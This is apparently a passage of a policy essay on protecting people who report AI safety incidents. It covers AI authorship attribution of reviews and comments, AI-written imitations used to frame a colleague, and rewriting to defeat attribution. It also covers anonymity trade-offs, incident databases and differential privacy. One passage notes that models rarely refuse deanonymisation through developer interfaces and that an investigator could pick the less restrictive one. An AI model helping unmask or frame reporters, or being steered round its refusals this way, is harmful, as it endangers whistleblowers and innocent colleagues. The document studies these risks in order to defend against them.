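If the laboratory dismissed whoever it thought was 65% likely to be the reporter, about one time in three it would punish someone who had not written the report. The real reporter might then have to choose between staying hidden and clearing a colleague's name. The colleague may also have trouble using a whistleblower law, because they made no report for it to protect.

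People who have complained before are especially likely to be suspected. In July 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of a *New York Times* story about warrantless surveillance searched the homes of William Binney and two other former NSA employees. The three had complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002 about a wasteful NSA programme. Prosecutors never charged them with the leak, and in 2008 a Justice Department lawyer named Thomas Tamm said publicly that he had contacted the newspaper.

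A list of suspects can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. In the ICML test, Fable 5.2 was told that the author must be on the list, but for 16% of the reviews the author was not, so any name it gave for those reviews was wrong. An employer could make the same mistake by considering only people who opened a file when the reporter had read it on a colleague's screen.

Someone could use AI to frame a colleague. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two Reddit comments in the style of each of several hundred users, giving it only their usernames and the forum. They then asked it who had written the comments. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it both knew well and could identify from genuine comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended target. A manager who relied on the model might be fooled, though the test doesn't show whether a human reader would be.

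Managers who use these tools should know that a name from a model is only a lead, and that the number beside it doesn't account for what the company already knows.

### What rewriting can hide

A reporter can ask an AI model to rewrite her account before she sends it. To test how much this helps, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognise while keeping the meaning the same. They made two versions of each text and asked Opus 5.5 to name the original author.

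| Kind of text | Right author named before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% |
| Public peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Short stories | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

Six researchers volunteered their private reviews, and rewriting the reviews more than halved the rate at which their authors were identified. The result was almost the same when Argon did both the rewriting and the identifying, with the rate falling from 41% to 15%. Rewriting hardly helped with papers, probably because their technical content remained. It also did little to hide well-known authors. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and of an average of 27.5 after rewriting.

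The researchers didn't test rewriting on the ICML reviews or test Fable 5.2 on rewritten texts. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 56% of the private reviews in their original form, compared with 41% for Opus 5.5, so it would probably do better than 16% on the rewritten ones too.

In the invented example, rewriting might reduce the ratio for Ana's report from 20 to 4. With 12 suspects, this would lower the laboratory's suspicion of her from 65% to 27%, but with three suspects it would lower it only from 91% to 67%.

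A reporter may be harder to identify if AI writes the report from the start than if it polishes her draft. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for about 4% of recent public reviews that detection software labelled as AI-written, and for 45% of those labelled human. The gap may have other causes, because reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known or contribute fewer ideas of their own. Still, it suggests that a reporter should give the model a plain list of facts and leave out her own phrasing and opinions.

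Rewriting can also target particular habits. Zhang and Zhang used their agent's explanation of which features pointed to an author to guide the revision. They report that this made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. A reporter could do something similar by using a model to find unusual phrases or favourite comparisons that might give her away, then changing them by hand.

Software that removes names offers limited protection. *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that these tools usually removed direct identifiers written in a standard form. Most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers, which are details that identify someone only in combination. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. Adding mathematical noise gave more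 protection but made the text much less useful.

Rewriting a report with an online chatbot creates another risk, because the chatbot's provider receives a copy and may keep it. If the reporter uses her employer's account, the employer might also be able to read it. A model running on her own computer avoids both problems, but downloadable models may not disguise a text as well.

Reporters can't rely on AI companies to block attempts to identify them. Even the models that refused most often did so for under 2% of the texts when accessed through the programming interfaces that developers use. Fable 5.2 was more cautious in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the programming interface. But an investigator could use the interface where the model refuses less often. Deleting old blog posts doesn't help against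 existing models, which have already learned from those posts.

### Protections that still work

The safest report contains none of the reporter's prose. A trusted intermediary can interview her, write its own account and leave out facts that only a few people know. The employer then has none of her wording to compare with her other writing. A form with fixed answers also reveals little about who she is, as does a survey that adds false complaints at random. An anonymous channel such as SecureDrop hides where a message came from but not its writing style, so the recipient should not pass on or publish the original text.

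Old reports need protection too, because someone could later use a better model to identify who wrote them. In the Reddit test, Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17% of the comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified who wrote 31%. This improvement strengthens the case for NASA's practice of destroying the original aviation reports.

Reporters keep their legal rights after they are identified, and those rights matter most when a reporter can't stay hidden. If only three people knew about the cancelled test, rewording the report won't make that group larger, but Ana could report a broader problem that more people knew about, such as pressure to skip tests.

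Testing these protections directly would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask 200 AI workers to write reports about realistic but invented incidents. An attacker would get the staff list, each person's public writing and, with permission, a sample of their work messages. The attacker would then try to identify each report's author from the original text, an AI-rewritten version, an intermediary's summary or a completed form, with 3, 12 or 300 people on the list.

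With 12 people, random guessing would be right 8% of the time. If the attacker named the right person for 15% of the summaries, a test with 200 reports would put the true rate at roughly 10–20%, which is precise enough to tell a small leak from a large one. Researchers should also ask some participants to disguise their writing, since real reporters might. Some reports should come from people who are not on the list, to measure how often the attacker confidently names someone who reported nothing.

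## Whether hiding the reporter makes reports less useful

A fixed-answer form or an intermediary's summary can hide Ana's writing style, but it gives investigators less information. People who handle reports have good reasons to prefer named ones, because they can question the reporter, check how she knows and later ask her to testify. A name may also discourage lies, because the recipient can hold the liar responsible. Without a name, an investigator may have to drop a true report because a single fact is missing.

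The SEC's annual report for fiscal 2025 describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions involving numerous entities, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. Someone who only sends an unsigned letter can't give that kind of help, but a reporter who stays in touch through a lawyer or a codename can give some of it.

These advantages matter only if Ana would still report without anonymity. If she wouldn't, the fair comparison is between her anonymous report and no report, and even a vague warning may lead an auditor to open the right file.

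There is little evidence on how many reports would be lost if reporters had to be named. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety* blames hospitals' mandatory, named systems for "grave underreporting" of surgical errors, but it also presents its own anonymous reporting software as an alternative. *Improved Safety Event Reporting in Outpatient, Nonacademic Practices with an Anonymous, Nonpunitive Approach* compares reporting rates at 6 medical practices with those at 27 others. The six also received training and regular feedback, so the improvement can't be attributed to anonymity alone.

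### Two kinds of report in Colorado clinics

A project in Colorado let medical staff choose between anonymous and confidential reports, so the two can be compared. *Event Reporting to a Primary Care Patient Safety Reporting System* (Fernald, Pace and colleagues, 2004) describes the project's first two years, when 475 clinicians and staff at 33 practices took part. The researchers modelled the system on NASA's aviation reporting scheme, including its follow-up calls.

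The anonymous form had 17 questions. The confidential form asked only for a name, a phone number, a good time to call and a brief description, because an interviewer would ask for the rest. The project deleted the contact details within ten days. Teams of at least three people then coded 209 anonymous and 399 confidential reports and recorded which information was missing from each.

| Missing information | Anonymous | All confidential | Confidential, with any needed interview completed |
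|---|---|---|---|
| Who was involved | 27% | 15% | 11% |
| Details of the system fault, if there was one | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| What happened to the patient | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| At least one item | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| More than one item | 40% | 31% | 23% |

Confidential reports were more complete than anonymous ones, especially about who was involved and what had gone wrong in the system, but the two described what happened to the patient about equally well. About 10% of each kind described actual clinical harm, so the anonymous reports were not about more trivial events.

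The follow-up interview seems to have mattered more than having the reporter's name. Of the 57 confidential reports for which interviewers tried and failed to complete a follow-up, 51 (89%) had at least one gap, a count found by subtracting the last column from the one before it. That is much worse than the anonymous reports, which came from people who had at least answered a long form. People who are hard to reach may also write worse reports, but a phone number is clearly of little use if it doesn't lead to an interview.

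The anonymous option produced 69 reports with no gaps, compared with 178 from the confidential form. If the project had accepted only confidential reports, about 74% of the anonymous reporters would have had to switch to make up for the lost 69, assuming they wrote complete reports as often as the other confidential reporters did. Nobody knows how many would have switched.

Staff chose whether to report confidentially or anonymously, so the two sets of reports could differ for other reasons. Doctors and other clinicians made 55% of their reports confidentially, compared with 84% for nursing staff. Clinicians may have seen different events or had less time to write. Fernald and colleagues conclude that confidential reports are better for understanding errors, but that anonymous ones may be enough to find patterns worth investigating. *Patient safety and safety culture in primary health care*,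 a later systematic review, found no single reporting method superior and recommended a mixture.

### What hotline figures can and can't show

Company hotlines provide much more data, but the data comes from firms that sell hotline services. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, reports that 56% of its cases were anonymous.

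Investigators at the median organisation confirmed all or part of 44% of allegations, counting named and anonymous reports together. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of phone reports, yet NAVEX says that investigators confirmed web reports at a higher rate. This suggests that anonymity does not make reports much harder to confirm, but the evidence is only indirect, because people who type a report may also have more time to check their facts.

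Follow-up is still a weakness. A codename makes a conversation possible, but at the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system at least once, up from 26% the year before. In Colorado, interviewers completed 84% of the follow-ups they attempted, though the project paid practices $50 for each interview.

Even a direct comparison of confirmation rates could mislead, because people hide their names more often for some subjects than for others. Only 8% of NAVEX's data-privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74% of all reports on that subject. For complaints about incivility at work, 43% were anonymous and investigators confirmed less than half of the total. A difference in confirmation rates between named and anonymous reports could therefore partly reflect what the reports were about. Product quality and safety is closer to AI hazards, and 18%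 of reports on that subject were anonymous, with investigators confirming 69% of all reports on it.

When calculating the share of reports confirmed, NAVEX also leaves out cases that investigators closed for insufficient information, which is the problem that worries critics of anonymity. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports, closes 40 as too vague and confirms 24 of the other 60. The rate would be 40%. If it also receives 100 named reports, closes 10 as too vague and confirms 40 of the other 90, the rate for those would be 44%. The two rates are similar, even though the company confirmed 40 of the named reports and only 24 of the anonymous ones.

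### Sorting tips and resisting false ones

A popular reporting channel can require a lot of sorting. Beri and Baker cite SEC figures for fiscal 2024, when the agency received about 24,980 whistleblower tips and rewarded 47 people. Two people sent more than half of those tips. The law firm Carlton Fields calculates in *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* that everyone else sent about 11,000, the same as the year before.

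| Fiscal year | Tips | From the same two people | From everyone else | People rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 | 47 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | 48 |

In fiscal 2026 the SEC made 65 individual whistleblower awards, worth more than $158 million in total (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The number of awards doesn't show how many tips were useful, because awards often come years after a tip, smaller cases don't qualify for one, and a tip can help an investigation without earning its sender anything.

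Reading tips takes fairly little staff time. If each takes 15 minutes, 27,000 tips would take 6,750 hours, or about a year's work for four full-time employees. Checking them takes far longer. If 5% deserve 40 hours of work each, that adds 54,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 30 employees. Beri and Baker cite estimates that the SEC's team has only 30 to 50 people. The agency also has other submissions to read, and Orrick (2026) reports that it received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025.

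The SEC could tell that 12,000 tips came from the same two people. A channel that gives every anonymous report a new code would hide this. Letting reporters reuse a codename would help staff recognise a reliable source, but someone sending nuisance reports could switch to a new one. Names also make penalties possible. In fiscal 2025 the SEC barred five people from its programme for repeatedly filing frivolous award claims.

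Investigators have often trusted detailed reports more than vague ones, but detail is now a less useful test of credibility because a language model can write hundreds of detailed, plausible tips in an afternoon. An AI office should therefore give more weight to a fact it can check, such as the location of a log file, than to a convincing story.

False tips do the most damage when they lead to penalties. Beri and Baker point out that if false tips succeed often enough, companies will expect to be fined whatever they do. Suppose a required test costs a laboratory $10 million, and the fine for skipping it is $50 million. The laboratory has a 30% chance of being fined if it skips the test and, because of false tips, a 5% chance if it runs it. Running the test then reduces its expected fines by 25% of $50 million, or $12.5 million, which is more than the test costs. If false tips raise the 5%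 chance to 15%, running the test reduces expected fines by only $7.5 million, and skipping it becomes cheaper.

That is a reason to demand proof before imposing a penalty, but not to refuse anonymous tips. A report made from a bad motive can also be true. At least a third of the well-known whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have a grudge, but their reports had been successful enough to make them famous.

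### Learning from an incident and punishing someone for it

How much a missing detail matters depends on what the recipient plans to do with the report. Wei and Heim distinguish systems for learning, which help people prevent future incidents, from systems for accountability, which correct or penalise whoever was responsible for an incident. If five hospitals anonymously report that an AI tool confuses two drugs, other hospitals can start checking its output for that mistake. But to fine the company that sold the tool, a regulator would have to prove what the company knew and when.

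Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and found no single rule about anonymity that suited them all. A lack of confidentiality discourages individuals from reporting and may also skew which incidents recipients hear about. But most systems that require companies to report are open or confidential rather than anonymous. A company has less need to hide from a regulator that already supervises it.

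Wei and Heim think anonymity can suit accountability systems when an individual reporter shares no responsibility for the incident, as with a member of the public or an employee who saw someone else's misconduct. People who were involved in the incident may prefer a confidential learning system that also protects them from punishment. But Wei and Heim warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and difficult to follow up, which can hinder accountability.

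Both points can be true, because Ana's tip doesn't have to prove anything if the attorney general can demand the laboratory's records. The tip is much less useful to an incident database, which can't demand them.

Other people can sometimes fill gaps in a report, and so can the organisation that receives it. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources. An abstract in *2015 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* describes a medical-physics database that accepts a very brief notice, anonymously if the reporter wishes. A staff member then phones the facility and completes the record. This works well for an honest mistake, but a manager who had falsified a test would learn from the call that someone had noticed.

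### What an AI report needs to contain

AI developers often can't act on a report because it doesn't identify exactly which system failed. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it, and the location, because laws differ from place to place. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only three of the 12 allow anonymity.

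An investigator will usually want more than those four details to reproduce or verify a failure. Several of the most useful details also reduce the number of people who could have made the report.

| Detail | Why it is useful | Effect on the anonymity set |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Lets the investigator test the same system | Small for a public model, large for an unreleased one |
| Access path, such as a website, programming interface or internal tool | The same model may behave differently in each | Small for a public website, large for an internal tool |
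| Location | Determines which laws apply | Small for a country, larger for an office |
| Prompts and settings | Allow the investigator to reproduce the failure | Large, because the company can search its records for the same text |
| Logs | Record what the system did | Large, because they may contain an account name or request number |
| Date and time | Help find matching records | Small for a month, large for an exact minute |
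| Internal documents | Show what the company knew | Large if few people opened them |
| Harm | Shows how urgent the problem is | Large if the victim is recognisable |

People who report harms can easily overlook that their prompts may identify them. A user might remove her name from a report but include the exact question that made a chatbot give dangerous medical advice. If the company keeps conversations, it can search for that question and find her account.

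An investigator can often reproduce the failure herself, which keeps the report useful without exposing the reporter. She opens her own account, words the question differently and sends the company the records of her conversation. The company can then fix the fault without any information from the original user. This doesn't work for past events inside a company, such as a cancelled safety test, or for a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

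Asking for more details also discourages people from reporting. The forms that Longpre and colleagues examined have between 7 and 53 fields. Their own form, FLARE-AI, requires only six and offers up to 30. Its questions depend on the type of problem. Reporters can create and download a report without identifying themselves or leaving a copy on the server, and then decide who should receive it. A box marked "share only with the investigator" beside each sensitive answer would be a useful addition to forms like this.

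### One report in three versions

Ana's laboratory is an example of how to divide the details. Suppose a manager stopped a biological-weapons test on 24 February after 290 of its 600 questions, but the laboratory's test register lists it as complete. Three employees saw this. About 40 worked on the laboratory's 25 tests for dangerous abilities that quarter.

| Detail | For the investigator | For the company | For the public |
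|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact unreleased version | Every model under test | An AI model |
| Test | Biological weapons, 290 of 600 questions | All 25 tests for dangerous abilities | A safety test |
| Date | 24 February | January to March | The year |
| Evidence | Where to find the log and the register entry | A request for all logs and the full register | None |
| People | The manager and the three employees | Omitted | Omitted |
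| Reporter | Ana's job and a way to send her questions | Omitted | Omitted |

**The investigator's version** lets the attorney general's staff check the allegation by counting the answers in one log. It also helps them detect tampering. If the laboratory later produces a log with 600 answers, they will know to check when the last 310 were created. If Ana wants to stay anonymous even to them, she can write under a codename, but she should include the log's location in her first message in case she never writes again.

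**The company's version** is a new letter, with none of Ana's wording, requesting the register and logs of all 25 tests. If each test takes two hours to check, checking them all takes 50 hours instead of two. Because the request is wider, someone who had only the letter could narrow the possible reporters to 40 people, rather than three. The manager who stopped the test may still guess why the letter came, so sending the same letter to other laboratories helps.

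Once staff find the mismatch, they can confront the laboratory with its own records, but they will still need witnesses to establish who stopped the test and why. They can interview all 40 employees, including Ana, and ask everyone the same questions. Ana can then testify about what she saw without saying that she reported it. She shouldn't lie if asked whether she made the report, so the interviewers need to agree beforehand not to ask anyone that question.

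The public version of a report might read, "A developer recorded a safety test as complete although staff had stopped it early." That isn't enough to hold anyone responsible, but other laboratories can learn from it by setting their software to compare the number of answers with the number of questions before it marks a test as complete.

If the laboratory plans to release the model tomorrow, the attorney general may have to drop the wider request and ask only about the one test. Before narrowing the request, investigators should ask Ana whether any other record could explain their interest in that test.

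### Testing channels instead of reports

Colorado's staff chose how to report, as do people who use company hotlines. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning each workplace a single channel, which would be named, confidential, or anonymous with a codename. They would then count the real problems each type of channel uncovered per 1,000 employees. That count would be lower if reports were too vague to lead anywhere or if people didn't report at all.

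At NAVEX's median rates of about 1.65 reports per 100 employees a year, with 44% confirmed, an organization would have roughly seven confirmed problems per 1,000 employees each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase in that rate, such a study would need about 39,000 employees in each group for a year, and more if workplaces differed greatly. No AI laboratory is that large, so the study would have to take place in hospitals or across large technology companies.

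A smaller experiment could measure how much follow-up helps investigators with AI reports in particular. Researchers would plant faults in test systems, ask engineers to report them, and give the reports to investigators. Some investigators could phone the reporter, some could message a reporter known only by a codename, and some would have only the text. If investigators could reproduce 50% of the faults from text alone and 70% with codename messaging, about 93 reports in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If codename messaging worked nearly as well as a phone call, an AI office would have little reason to insist on names. If it didn't, the office could offer confidential interviews and keep the anonymous channel for people who would otherwise stay silent.

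## What an incident database can publish without exposing reporters

An investigator can keep a reporter's details confidential, but the reporter's employer can read anything an incident database publishes. The best-known public collections of AI incidents mostly avoid exposing insiders by taking their facts from news stories and other public sources, but as a result they miss much of what insiders know.

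### What the main collections ask for

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which belongs to the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone. Independent researchers run AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies that also takes submissions from anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that gathers incidents from the news, and it has separately designed a reporting framework for governments. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, collects reports mainly about attacks on AI systems. FLARE-AI, a form built by Longpre and colleagues, prepares a report that the reporter can send to several organisations.

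The numbers of fields in the table come from Longpre and colleagues, who examined the other four forms between July and September 2025.

| Collection | Required fields | Name required? | Who receives the report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 7 of 19 | No | Its editors | A summary, the source's text, and the submitter's name or "Anonymous" |
| AIAAIC | 9 of 10 | Yes | AIAAIC | An entry without the contributor's details |
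| OECD framework | 7 of 29 | No anonymous option | Governments that use it | Some reports, though the public can't submit any |
| MITRE | 15 of 53 | No anonymous option | MITRE and organisations it coordinates with | Nothing, as the form has no route to publication |
| FLARE-AI | 6 of up to 30 | No | Whoever the reporter chooses | Whatever the recipients publish |

Submitting anonymously to the AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly hides a reporter's identity from the database's readers. Its *Privacy Policy* lets people submit as "Anonymous", while those who give a name may appear on a public leaderboard. The site logs every visitor's IP address and the time of the visit, and its operator may disclose the data it holds if the law requires it. AIID also has a page for reviewing submissions, so others may see a revealing detail before an editor removes it.

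Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 96 incidents submitted as "Anonymous" by May 2024, or 15% of the total. Four named people had submitted almost half. The anonymous submitters weren't necessarily insiders, because someone who submits a newspaper article may simply not want the credit.

AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* requires an email address and a "(real) first and last name". AIAAIC promises to handle all reports "in strict confidence" but does not say when it will delete the names. The form runs on Google Forms, so reporters also have to trust Google. NASA's aviation reporting scheme mails the reporter's name back to them and keeps no copy.

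MITRE's form is the longest of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues compared. MITRE can share reports with other organisations, which may include the company that made the faulty system. An outside researcher wants this, but if the reporter works for that company, her report could reach her own managers. The OECD framework is harder to judge because governments, including that of the Netherlands, use it internally.

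FLARE-AI gives reporters the most control, but at its launch in July the demonstration version delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Reporters who choose to enter an email address should check the finished file before sending it, because the sample report that Longpre and colleagues printed includes its author's address.

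FLARE-AI's design also calls for replacing reporters' identifiers with hashes, which are scrambled codes that cannot be directly reversed. A hash gives weak protection if the identifier is a work email address and the scrambling uses no secret key, because an employer with 3,000 staff could scramble every staff address in the same way and look for a match.

### What public sources leave out

AIID's rules make it a poor place for an insider to disclose an incident that isn't already public. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs editors to start each record from a publicly accessible source, such as a court filing or a news report. The Agent Incident Registry, run by an AI security company, has a similar rule and sets aside anything its staff can't verify. These rules are reasonable for organisations that can't demand a company's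 records and so have no other way to check an unsigned accusation.

The technologist at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned his supervisor about a faulty AI tool before publishing a blog post about it. AIID could have used the blog post but not the warning. If the department had refused him permission to publish, AIID would have had no usable source until someone else wrote about the tool.

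Atherton and McGregor accept a first-hand social-media post when no other direct evidence exists. Ana, the tester whose laboratory recorded an unfinished biological-weapons test as complete, could post her account online and submit the link. But AIID keeps a full copy of its sources, so even if she deleted the post the next day, her laboratory could still compare the copy with her other writing to identify her.

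Even then, her report might not count as an incident. The guide normally excludes test failures that have no consequences outside testing. Nobody has yet been harmed by the unfinished test, so editors would probably file her report as an "issue", their term for a hazard that hasn't led to a harmful event. Aviation's reporting scheme exists largely to collect such warnings before anyone gets hurt.

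Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database may underrepresent harms inside private organisations, and warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates. In the May 2024 data, *The Guardian* was the largest source, with 143 reports. A fault that no journalist has heard about is unlikely to appear in the database.

Companies have little reason to disclose AI failures themselves. Agarwal and Nene (2025) write in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that telecommunications operators are often reluctant to do so because of commercial sensitivities and reputational risk. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to FLARE-AI, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Nobody can measure how many from public sources alone.

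At a US government workshop in May, Turri (2026) suggested two remedies in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*. One is a de-identified channel through which whistleblowers and engineers could describe failures in detail. The other is a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate. Either would collect facts that no newspaper has printed, so it couldn't publish its reports as freely as the AI Incident Database (AIID) does.

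### Chat logs and the people in them

For users and victims, the best evidence of harm is often a conversation full of private facts. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her medicine for bipolar disorder, and it tells her she can. In the same conversation she has mentioned her husband's restaurant, her daughter's school and a colleague's drinking. She deletes her name and sends the conversation to a database, which publishes it. Her husband, daughter and colleague never agreed to this, but a neighbour who knows the restaurant could identify the whole family, and someone at her office might recognise the colleague.

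AIID protects victims' privacy more in its summaries than in its copies of sources. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out a victim's name when it adds nothing and to use a description such as "elderly scam victims" instead. They are more willing to name people who go public as complainants or whistleblowers. But they tell editors to preserve the complete text of each source without rewriting it, so if a newspaper named a victim or quoted her messages, AIID's copy does too.

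There is a good reason for the rule, since editing the sources would make them less reliable as evidence, but it can disadvantage people who later change their minds. The woman might persuade a newspaper to remove her name and still find it in the database's copy of the article. AIID recognises in its privacy policy that people in the EU and California have a right to request deletion of their personal data, but her husband and her colleague would first have to discover that the database mentions them.

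AI agents worsen the problem because they can read a person's files and messages while carrying out a task. To investigate security failures in agents, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording all messages between the agent and its user, the agent's reasoning, and the data it read or changed. If the agent managed someone's inbox, the record would include emails from people who had never used the agent. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months once its postponed duties apply.

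Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation should keep from the part it should disclose. They point out that careless disclosure could invite attacks. If a system's owner has to report security failures, someone might break in purely in the hope that the report will reveal confidential information.

FLARE-AI is designed to scan free text automatically for personal information. Tests of other tools suggest that such software will catch a phone number more reliably than a mention of the family restaurant. An investigator who can reproduce the chatbot's bad advice with a new account can publish the new conversation instead of the reporter's. If she can't, a one-sentence summary may be enough: "A chatbot told a user with a serious mental illness that it was safe to stop taking prescribed medicine."

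Sending child sexual abuse material to a database can be a crime, even when it is evidence. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves such material and, if so, directs the reporter to the proper authorities without accepting a submission.

### Publishing categories instead of accounts

A repository of first-hand reports could publish only statistics. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. They give VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing computer-security incidents, as an example. Under this approach, Ana would choose "safety testing" from a menu and write nothing that could reveal her writing style.

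The usual safeguard is a minimum group size. For example, a reporting hub that receives 900 reports in a year, each from a different person, might hide any category with fewer than 10 reports.

| Subject of the report | Reports received | Number published |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misleading answers | 612 | 612 |
| Privacy | 201 | 201 |
| Security | 84 | 84 |
| Biological-weapons testing | 3 | Hidden |

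If the hub also publishes the total of 900, anyone can subtract the three visible numbers, which add up to 897, and find that the hidden one is 3. Ana's laboratory recently cut short a biological-weapons test, so its managers would suspect that at least one of those three reports came from their staff. Only three people saw what happened, and each of them would come under suspicion.

The hub can prevent the subtraction by combining the last two rows into "Security and weapons testing", with 87 reports. But the published table would then no longer mention biological weapons, the subject of the hub's most alarming finding of the year. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the general trade-off, which is that very narrow categories can identify people while very broad ones hide important differences between incidents.

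A minimum of 10 reports also doesn't guarantee that a reporter has many people to hide among. Suppose 10 members of a 12-person team report the same fault, and the hub publishes "10 reports" beside the team's product. The count meets the minimum, but if only the team could have known about the fault, a manager can infer that each member has an 83% chance of being a reporter.

Someone who knows the rule can also exploit it by sending fake reports, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn. If Ana's laboratory files nine reports about biological-weapons testing under invented names, the category grows to 12 and the hub publishes it. The laboratory subtracts its own nine and learns that there were three other reports.

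### Adding noise to the counts

Adding random noise to the counts protects against both subtractions, because nobody outside the hub knows the exact numbers. The hub can choose the amount of noise using differential privacy, which limits how much one report can change the probability of anything an observer sees. The parameter ε sets that limit. The standard method for counts is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes values near zero most likely. If each person files one report, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 2.8 reports when ε = 0.5.

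| True count | Range that contains 95% of the published counts | Standard deviation of the noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 894 to 906 | 0.3% |
| 84 | 78 to 90 | 3% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 94% |

The noise makes no practical difference to a total of 900, but it makes a count of 3 unreliable. A true count of 3 for biological-weapons testing would have an 11% chance of being published as zero or lower, which would suggest that nobody had complained. A category with no reports would have the same chance of showing 3 or more. The uncertainty that protects the reporters therefore also prevents readers from telling three serious warnings from random error.

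With ε = 0.5, one report can make any published count at most 1.65 times as likely. If Ana's laboratory thought there was a 50% chance that she had reported, the count could raise its estimate to at most 62%. This limit holds even if the laboratory knows about every other report, including any fake ones it submitted.

This limit covers a single table in which each report appears once. If the hub also publishes the overall total and counts by company and by month, Ana's report affects four sets of numbers. At ε = 0.5 for each, the combined ε is 2, and the laboratory's estimate could rise from 50% to 88%. To bring the limit back to 62%, the hub would have to set ε at 0.125 for each set, which raises the standard deviation to 11.3. The total would still be accurate to within a few per cent, but the count of 84 security reports would be fairly rough.

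Frequent updates cause the same problem. If the hub refreshes a running total every week, each update includes Ana's report and gives the laboratory another look at it. Publishing once a year would expose her less, but a warning could be almost a year old by the time other laboratories read it.

### Why noise can't protect a story

A hub can change a count from 84 to 81 and leave it useful, but no similar adjustment works for Ana's account of the test. If it moves the date from February to March, her manager will still recognise the event, and a researcher looking for a pattern over time will be misled.

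The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. If Ana hadn't reported, the hub would have had no chance of publishing her account. Her report is allowed only to multiply that chance, and any multiple of zero is zero, so no value of ε, however large, would let the hub publish her account whenever she reports.

A more promising idea is to train a language model on all the reports, with noise added during training, and publish new, fictional reports that it generates. The model can learn what hundreds of real reports have in common without copying any of them. But the same limit applies. Suppose that without Ana's report, the published collection would have a 1% chance of mentioning a falsified biological-weapons test. With her report and ε = 0.5, that chance could rise to at most 1.65%, so readers would almost certainly learn nothing from her.

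With ε at 5, her report could make such a mention up to 148 times as likely. But the laboratory could then go from 50% to 99% certain that she had reported. Xin and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they added noise to text.

Invented reports have another drawback for an incident database, whose readers need to know what really happened. A realistic account of a failure that never occurred could damage a company's reputation and waste an investigator's time. Invented reports are better suited to testing the software that sorts reports.

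The hub could instead have a person or a language model summarise ten similar reports and leave out any detail that appears in only one. A summary such as "Several developers recorded unfinished tests as complete" would be a useful warning. But this method gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and the hub can't use it until similar reports arrive.

### Showing different readers different amounts

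The conflict between publishing useful detail and protecting reporters is hard to avoid, because rare, detailed reports are usually both the most useful and the most likely to identify the people who wrote them. One more report of a wrong answer is easy to hide among hundreds of similar ones but adds little to them. A single account of how a laboratory falsified a test record could change how every other laboratory keeps its records, but very few people could have written it.

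One response is tiered access, giving different readers different amounts of detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying a report's contents according to whether it is for the public, someone trying to reproduce the failure, or a court. The public might see only a broad category, while an approved researcher could read the technical history and a judge could see the original evidence. This keeps the details available to people who can learn from them or act on them.

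Deciding who belongs in each tier is harder. FLARE-AI's design would give incident databases only public information and send developers the full technical details. That works well when someone outside the company finds a fault in a chatbot, since the developer has to fix it. It is wrong for Ana's report, because the developer is her employer. For an employee's report, the company should be in one of the tiers with the least access.

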